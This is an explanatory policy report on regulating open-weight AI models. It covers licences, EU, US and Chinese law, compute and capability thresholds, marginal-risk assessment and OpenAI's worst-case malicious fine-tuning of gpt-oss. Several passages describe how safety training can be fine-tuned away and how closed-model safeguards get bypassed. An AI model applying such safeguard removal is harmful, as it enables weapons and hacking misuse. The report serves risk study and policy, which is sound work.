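# Rules on releasing open-weight AI models: assessing misuse risk, effects on the open ecosystem, and the gap to closed models

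## What open weights are and why their release is hard to regulate

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that the model applies to its input to produce an output. In a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, software converts text into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation with the weights, producing a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights are stored in files that cost almost nothing to copy.

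Anyone who has the files can run the model on their own or rented computers, without an account with the developer. They can also study its internal calculations, train it further, combine it with other models and share copies. Several governments are deciding whether to restrict publishing such files. US officials debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

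### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

Many people call these models "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) uses the phrase but explains that, for AI, it mainly means open weights. In ordinary software the term is stricter, covering only programs whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute. A model's weights do not show how its developer made it, and nobody can rebuild it from scratch without the training code and data. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, which sets the standard for software licences, and found that none included the training-data information the definition requires.

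Licences differ too. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash carries the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. Meta attached restrictions to its Llama 2 models, so CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues against calling them open source. A law that exempts "open-source AI" could exempt nearly every downloadable model or almost none of the important ones, depending on how it defines the phrase.

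A closed model is one that outsiders can access only through services its developer controls. Bengio and colleagues order the levels of access between full secrecy and full openness roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
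| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BigScience's BLOOM |
| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use | Ai2's OLMo |

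The download matters for a rule on releases because the developer loses control over the downloaded copy. A customer who adapts a model through an API still depends on a service that the developer can change or switch off.

### Five properties that matter for policy

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) identifies five properties that distinguish open-weight models: broad access, customisation, local use, and the developer's inability to recall a model or monitor its use.

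Access is broad because a developer that tries to limit a download to certain people cannot stop them from sharing it. Skill and hardware still limit who can use the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网, *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive but needs a cluster of specialised chips to run at a useful speed. Hugging Face (2026), the company whose website hosts most open models, reported that the median model downloaded in 2025 had only 406 million parameters. The typical download may therefore be very different from the models that worry security agencies.

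Users can customise an open-weight model more deeply than a model they can only reach through an API. The main method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour or skills. A clinic might fine-tune a general model on its own records so that the model drafts medical notes in the clinic's usual style. Users can also compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which lets it run on cheaper machines.

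In a related technique called distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, without needing the stronger model's weights. This complicates any rule that names particular models. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted the use of DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, pointed out that Nvidia has long relied on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models, and that it is unclear whether the order applies to them.

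Organizations that run a model locally can keep their data in-house. Kapoor and colleagues single out healthcare and finance, where confidentiality rules can make it hard to send records to an outside company.

The fourth property is that nobody can recall a release. A hosting site can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier to casual misuse, but determined people can find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. People also publish modified versions, and by March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the family published by the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

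Finally, the developer does not see what people do with the model, and how much anyone else sees depends on where it runs. On a private computer, there may be no observer. A general cloud provider rents out machines and may not know which models are on them. Companies that specialise in hosting models do know, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with them. This gives a regulator some influence over use after release, but only for users who choose such a host.

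### The trade-off

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as training that makes it refuse to help build a weapon. Others operate outside it. For example, Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close a customer's account, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). When a developer publishes weights, only the built-in safeguards come with them, and fine-tuning can remove those. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for another purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

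The features that make open weights useful also take away the developer's means of stopping misuse. A hospital wants a model that runs on its own servers, keeps patient records private and does not change without notice. A start-up wants one that it can rebuild around its product without asking permission or paying for each request. An attacker who downloads the same files gets the same privacy, stability and freedom to alter them, and the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account. Some law-abiding users also want to be able to remove safeguards. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models at home, found members who sought out that ability and saw it as a benefit because they objected to companies deciding what they may ask.

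Closed models are also vulnerable. Attackers still find prompts that get past their safeguards, customers with fine-tuning access can sometimes undo safety training, and someone could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025. The difference between open and closed models is therefore one of degree when it comes to removing safeguards, but nearly absolute when it comes to recalling a model after release.

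Releasing open weights is hard to regulate because nobody can screen users once the weights are public. The law can require the provider of a closed service to check who its customers are and cut off the dangerous ones, but public weights are available to hospitals and attackers alike. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's models were allegedly used in Chinese military work that the licence forbade. Rules can still treat models differently according to their capabilities, delay a release or attach conditions to it, and regulate the companies that distribute or host the files. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that even export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

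### Marginal risk and the capability gap

Only marginal risk counts against releasing an open-weight model. This is the risk that the release adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible. If a new model writes fraudulent emails no better than one that criminals downloaded last year, its marginal risk for fraud is close to zero. If it is the first downloadable model that can break into well-defended networks, its marginal risk may be large, even if a closed model could do the same months earlier, because the closed model came with monitoring.

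The measure has a weakness that the OECD's *AI openness* calls the "boiling frog" effect. If assessors compare each release only with the one before, each increase in risk can look acceptable while the total risk grows. Ten releases that each raised a risk by 5 per cent would together raise it by 63 per cent.

Marginal risk depends heavily on how far open models trail closed ones. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the best closed model and the best open-weight one. It can be expressed in test points or as a length of time, and in months it is usually called the lag. Bengio and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's closed o1 on several benchmarks. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December, so the lag was about four months if R1 matched the preview and less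 than two if it matched the full version. Mozilla's estimate for September 2026 was again a little over four months. The lag gives defenders a preparation window, the time between a capability's first appearance in closed models and its arrival in open-weight models, which nobody can switch off.

### A short history of open releases

The argument over whether to publish weights is older than ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version, citing the danger that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in steps and the complete model that November. OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until August 2025. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but within about a week copies were circulating on file-sharing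 networks. Meta released Llama 2 that July to almost anyone who accepted its licence, and for the next two years the Llama family was the usual starting point for open development.

DeepSeek-R1 shifted the lead in open models from American to Chinese companies. Other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek in publishing models openly. Baidu, for example, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks downloads, derived models and use, finds that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. That September, Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*.

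The leading open-weight models of 2026 have been mostly Chinese, and they have replaced one another quickly. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. By 20 October, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open model in the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Within days Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected to rank first once its weights were released. After the release, it ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth among all models on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they perform in users' real tasks. The strongest American model under a permissive licence in October was Beam, from the start-up Reflection. Much of the future supply therefore depends on the Chinese government, which Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight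 Models?*, finds has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

### What an impact assessment must answer

An impact assessment is a structured estimate of what a proposed rule would change, compared with not adopting it. For a rule on open weights, the assessment has to cover eight questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What would the rule require, of whom and for which models, and what would happen without it?
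2. How much misuse would it prevent, counting only the marginal risk?
3. Could checks before release, or better safeguards, achieve the same without a restriction?
4. How far do open-weight models trail closed ones, in which skills and by which measure?
5. What do open releases contribute to competition, research and independence, and how much of that would the rule remove?
6. How would developers, users and attackers respond, above all by substitution, meaning a move to another model that the rule does not reach?
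7. How do these estimates combine, given how uncertain each one is, and which version of the rule comes out best?
8. Should a government publish an official figure for the capability gap, and should its rules tighten or loosen as that figure moves?

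## Defining the rule and the baseline it is compared with

"Regulating open-weight models" can mean asking a company to publish a summary of its training data, or making it illegal to host a model's weights. These differ so much in cost and effect that an assessment has to start from something close to a legal text. That text must specify which models the rule covers, who must comply, when the duty begins, and what happens if a model fails a test or a developer ignores the rule. The assessor also needs a baseline, which is the law and behaviour expected if the government does not adopt the rule.

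### Kinds of rule

Most proposals belong to one of six types, though a single bill may combine several.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Developers | At release and afterwards | Only as a penalty for not disclosing |
| Mandatory testing | Developers, sometimes with an official evaluator | Before release | Only if the law says what follows a failed test |
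| Tiered or delayed release | Developers | From first limited access to full publication | Yes, until the developer meets a condition or a period ends |
| Licensing | Developers or exporters | Before publication or transfer abroad | Yes |
| Ban on certain foreign models | Users, hosts or government suppliers | After publication | No, it limits use in one country |
| Safe harbour | Developers that choose to join | When they claim the protection | No, it rewards releases that meet its terms |

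Under a disclosure duty, the developer still decides whether to publish the weights. The duty costs little and prevents misuse only indirectly, by giving regulators and customers information they can act on.

Testing rules vary far more, because the law can attach any consequence to a bad result, or none. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation overran its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. A missed deadline does more damage with open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw the model if CAISI finds a serious flaw a week later. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes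 a review that must determine whether a model is safe to release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that reviews have no force unless the law also bans models that fail. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, advised in 2024 that the government define which models need testing before their weights become widely available.

Under tiered release, a developer opens a model in stages. Özcan and colleagues want each stage to depend on demonstrated safety, and they want government AI safety institutes to develop the risk thresholds and test methods. They object that each company now sets its own standard. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for biological and similar weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better on aggregate benchmarks. General benchmarks are weak evidence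 about weapons knowledge, so the comparison is a better argument for a common standard than for the claim that the two models were equally dangerous.

Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has published a plan that, according to SmarterX, begins with a monitored API and widens access only when the evidence supports it. A simpler rule would set a fixed waiting period between releasing a model and releasing its weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and voluntarily waited two weeks before making the weights available for download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A delay reduces misuse only if defenders use the time, for example by using the hosted version to find and repair software flaws.

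Licensing reverses the default, so that nobody may publish a covered model without permission. The nearest US precedent, a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025, required export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted any model that its developer had published. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reasoning that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". The department dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. A new licensing rule would face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

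Bans on foreign models usually apply to users, because the developer is beyond the government's legal reach. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes two American proposals. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using or buying models made by "foreign entities of concern", and from acquiring software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill names ten Chinese companies and also covers "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted system through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Neither was law in October 2026. Section 1651 would require defence contractors to trace which earlier models a model was derived from, which is hard for a model family with as many derivatives as Qwen.

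A safe harbour offers legal protection in exchange for conduct that the government wants, and any assessment of one has to identify which liability it removes. Leading American labs have asked for antitrust protection so that they can cooperate on security threats and against distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes granting this only to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. It argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around. Another kind of safe harbour would shield open developers from liability if they followed set safety steps. The Institute for Security and Technology's analysis instead treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe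 harbour, as the backstop that gives other obligations their force.

### The law in December 2026

#### European Union

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules. It covers "general-purpose AI models". Under a rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication. Providers must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them.

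Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* calls the conditions for the exemption stringent. The licence must allow free use, modification and redistribution. The provider may not charge for the model and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. A downloadable model whose licence excludes very large companies would not qualify.

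The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but a provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. Providers of such models must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks, whether or not they publish the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

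Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also require a provider to take a model off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) confirms that enforcement against general-purpose models went ahead. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

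#### United States

Two states have disclosure laws that make no exception for open weights, though neither law requires developers to get permission before publishing a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring its text close to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report incidents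 within 72 hours.

The federal government completed a voluntary review programme in August 2026 without publishing its text. Park's *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* describes 30 days of early access for CAISI to test a model's hacking ability. The programme covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk, according to insiders cited in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Tech Brew suggests that open weights were left out because anyone can strip the safeguards that a review has approved, and because the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

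MacCarthy finds the exclusion illogical. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He sees no reason why this plan should exempt the newer model from the same tests. He also doubts that the programme is voluntary in practice, since the government can threaten uncooperative companies with export controls, as its June order against two Anthropic models showed. CAISI has still evaluated open-weight models, and it rated GLM-5.3 the strongest in cyber capability of those it had tested, about four months behind the US frontier. Congress is also considering a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reports.

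#### China

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts models with more than two trillion parameters. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from Chinese state media, explains that the draft also prohibits exporting models of any size if they were trained on data the state classes as "core", and restricts them if they were trained on "important" data. The draft also restricts AI agents above a certain performance level, and prohibits exporting them if they are built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

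The draft treats open releases leniently. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote the commerce ministry as offering automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, which let an exporter proceed almost as soon as it files. The controls don't cover technology already in the public domain or access through an API, but installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export. The automatic licence would not apply to technology on the prohibited list, such as AI that generates malicious code. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is on the restricted list, and the final text will have to specify when a general model that is good at this, such as GLM-5.3, falls under that entry.

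Meanwhile, exporters must register covered transfers before making them. These include licensing a technology for use abroad, according to the notice in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed their open releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is above the size limit, also came out after the draft. So far the procedure has been a formality, but in July officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

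### What a threshold catches

Almost every rule needs a trigger that determines which models it covers, and small choices in defining that trigger can decide whether the rule covers any open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes compute estimates alongside scores on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Eight points on the index is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

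| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Above the EU line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No |
| GLM-5 | Open | No estimate | 146.6 | Unknown |
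| Kimi K2.6 | Open | No estimate | 151.6 | Unknown |

GPT-5 took about eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scores less than two points higher, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but GPT-5 would still be over the EU compute threshold unless its figure is more than six times too high. GPT-4 is also over the threshold, although it scores 22 points below Kimi K2.5. The presumption of systemic risk therefore applies to an obsolete model but not to two much stronger ones from Moonshot and DeepSeek. If their licences qualify, the two companies need only a copyright policy and a training summary for these models, unless the Commission designates the models individually.

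The reason lies in how developers build these models. A common approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each fragment of text and D is the number of fragments in its training data. The six stands for two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion fragments. That gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, in line with Epoch AI's estimate. Distillation lowers the count further, because the developer benefits from computation that another company paid for.

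The same formula gives rough estimates for newer models. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If K3 was trained on 30 trillion fragments of text, it would cross the EU line by using more than 56 billion parameters at a time, or 2 per cent of the total. Kimi K2.5 uses about 3 per cent. At that share, K3 would come to roughly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Moonshot would lose the open-source exemption for it. According to Zhou, Reflection's Beam uses 23 billion parameters at a time. It would need about 72 trillion fragments to reach the line, more than twice Kimi K2.5's total. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 may therefore fall on both sides of the EU line, but all of them are probably below California's 10^26.

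A capability trigger applies when a model reaches a set level on chosen tests. A cut-off of 145 on Epoch AI's index would include every model in the table except GPT-4. But the margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from about 143 to 152, so a developer near the cut-off could dispute the result. A general index is also a poor measure of specific dangers. Tests of one skill are more relevant, but results near the cut-off are still open to dispute. EconoTimes reports that when Anthropic ran ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and the closed Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Raising the threshold from 12 to 13 per cent would therefore exclude GLM-5.3 but still cover the closed model.

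An advantage of using compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, but learns what a model can do only near the end. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's hacking skills grew faster than expected during post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour and skills. A rule can use both measures, with a compute threshold to determine who must test and the test results to determine what happens next. Third Way proposes to define frontier models by both training volume and capability. The compute threshold would have to be low, though. A threshold of 4 × 10^24 would cover Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but also OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scores only 141.

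China's two-trillion-parameter trigger is the easiest to check, since anyone can count the parameters in a published file. It covers Kimi K3 and leaves out Kimi K2.5 and Beam. A developer could avoid it by training a somewhat smaller model for longer.

### The July 2026 dispute as a choice between rules

American politicians and companies argued over most of these options in July 2026. Moonshot had just presented Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Reports then suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Officials also considered sanctions on Chinese labs for distilling American models, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called theft. A ban on use would bind American companies but leave the files on the internet. Sanctions would punish the developer and may or may not affect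 those who have already downloaded its models.

The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It concedes that open weights carry real risks, but it opposes a ban and argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories and was surprised that the letter defends distillation. The letter calls distillation a widely used technique and asks policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Google and OpenAI signed after first staying out. Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

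Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on their use by American businesses, he argued, would shield US labs from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He proposed three other measures:

- The US should sell no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
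- It should act against industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release, with less capable models exempt.

He disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted tests to settle the matter.

Critics replied that this would leave open models legal but make them much worse. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, makes this charge in the rest of his headline: "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He sees distillation as learning from observed results, much like the training of closed models on other people's books and websites. He also thinks it is less of a threat than officials suggest, because a distilled model can only come after the original and will usually be weaker. He compares open-weight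 models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and predicts that American restrictions would lead the world to build on foreign models instead.

The criticism fits some of Anthropic's measures better than others. Chip controls and action on distillation are meant to hold back Chinese developers, who publish most of the leading open-weight models. If they work as Amodei intends, future open releases will be weaker than they would have been, at least until other developers fill the gap. That would harm the open ecosystem even though no rule mentions open weights. Amodei accepts the effect on capability and defends it on national security grounds. He is mainly worried about authoritarian governments overtaking the US, whether or not they publish their models.

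The effect of mandatory testing depends on what happens to a model that does badly, which Amodei's statement leaves open. Evaluators would have good reason to test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. A law that blocked every model that gave serious help with hacking in that condition could amount to a ban on publishing frontier weights, while a law that only required developers to publish the results would hardly restrict anyone. Supporters of "testing for all capable models" could have either rule in mind, and an impact assessment would reach opposite conclusions about the two.

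### Comparing a rule with a moving baseline

Suppose Congress considered a rule that, from July 2027, would require anyone offering a model in the United States that exceeds a set score on a hacking test to give CAISI the weights 30 days before publishing them, and would bar publication if CAISI found a serious danger. California's SB 53 already requires a large American developer above its threshold to publish a risk assessment. For that developer, the new rule would add an independent test, a month's delay and a possible refusal, so an estimate of the rule's effect should count only those additions. A Chinese developer below the California threshold has fewer existing duties in the US, so the rule would change more for it on paper, but the practical change would depend on whether the US could enforce the rule.

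Companies also change the baseline. According to Zhou, Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October 2026 and said they cut the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. If that holds and other American labs follow, a law against distillation would prevent much less than it would have in July.

The largest uncertainty is Chinese policy. If the final export catalogue keeps automatic licences for open releases, Chinese developers will probably keep publishing strong models, and the effect of an American rule will depend on whether US users and hosts obey it. If the Chinese government restricts those releases, many of the models the American rule was meant to stop would never appear. A baseline that assumed a constant supply of Chinese models would then make the resulting reduction in risk and loss to the open ecosystem look like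 effects of the American rule. Until the catalogue is final, the estimates need two baselines, one for each outcome.

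## Estimating the misuse a rule would prevent

A rule can prevent only the marginal risk of the models it covers, because some attackers would have managed just as well with another model or with none. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating that risk. They adapted the steps from threat modelling, in which computer security specialists work out who might attack a system and how. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and does the following:

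1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning the harm to expect without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, after allowing for the existing risk and defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

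The second step matters because an open model that repeats what Wikipedia already contains about a dangerous pathogen adds no risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against their steps and found six incomplete.

They also assessed two cases themselves. They rated the marginal risk of attackers using open models to find software flaws as low, because attackers had long had automated tools for this and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They rated the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone, and people had already done so.

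The table applies the steps to cyberattack and biological weapons as things stood in late 2026.

| Step | Cyberattack | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals use a model to find and exploit weaknesses in many organisations | A small group uses a model to help it produce a known pathogen |
| Existing risk | High, since attackers already have automated tools and some access to closed models | Low in frequency, with much of the information already public |
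| Existing defences | Layered security, software updates, rewards for reporting flaws | Controls on dangerous materials, the difficulty of laboratory work, disease surveillance |
| Evidence of added risk | Strong for ability, recent and incomplete for actual harm | Test scores, with no known attack to learn from |
| Ease of defence | Fixes can reach users in days, but many organisations install them late | Vaccines and treatments take months or years |
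| Main uncertainty | How many attacks depend on open models | Whether attackers lack knowledge or practical skill |

There is less evidence on biology. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over internet access in finding the information needed for an attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. But both studies tested models that are now several generations old. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

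### Worst-case testing

Developers often check a model's safety by counting how many harmful requests it refuses. This reveals little about an open-weight model, because an attacker can train the refusals away. In worst-case testing before release, the developer fine-tunes its own model to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might, and then measures what the altered version can do.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI estimated its worst-case risks using a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch.

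The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its score on a general science test stayed about the same. They then trained one version for biology, teaching it to use a web browser and training it on specialist questions. They trained another for hacking on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small, deliberately vulnerable system.

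They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. For biology they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model with browsing. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

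The extra training made little difference in hacking. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misused tools and abandoning promising approaches, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

These results supported release in two ways. First, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, OpenAI's internal rules define High as giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Second, the marginal risk looked small, because on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

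OpenAI was judging its own product, but some of its choices made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. The team did not fine-tune the rival open models, for example, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But the training sets were small and the tools simple, and Wallace and colleagues accept that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. The comparison with o3 also assumes that attackers can already get past a closed model's safeguards. If they usually fail, gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison suggests.

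### What has changed since the gpt-oss study

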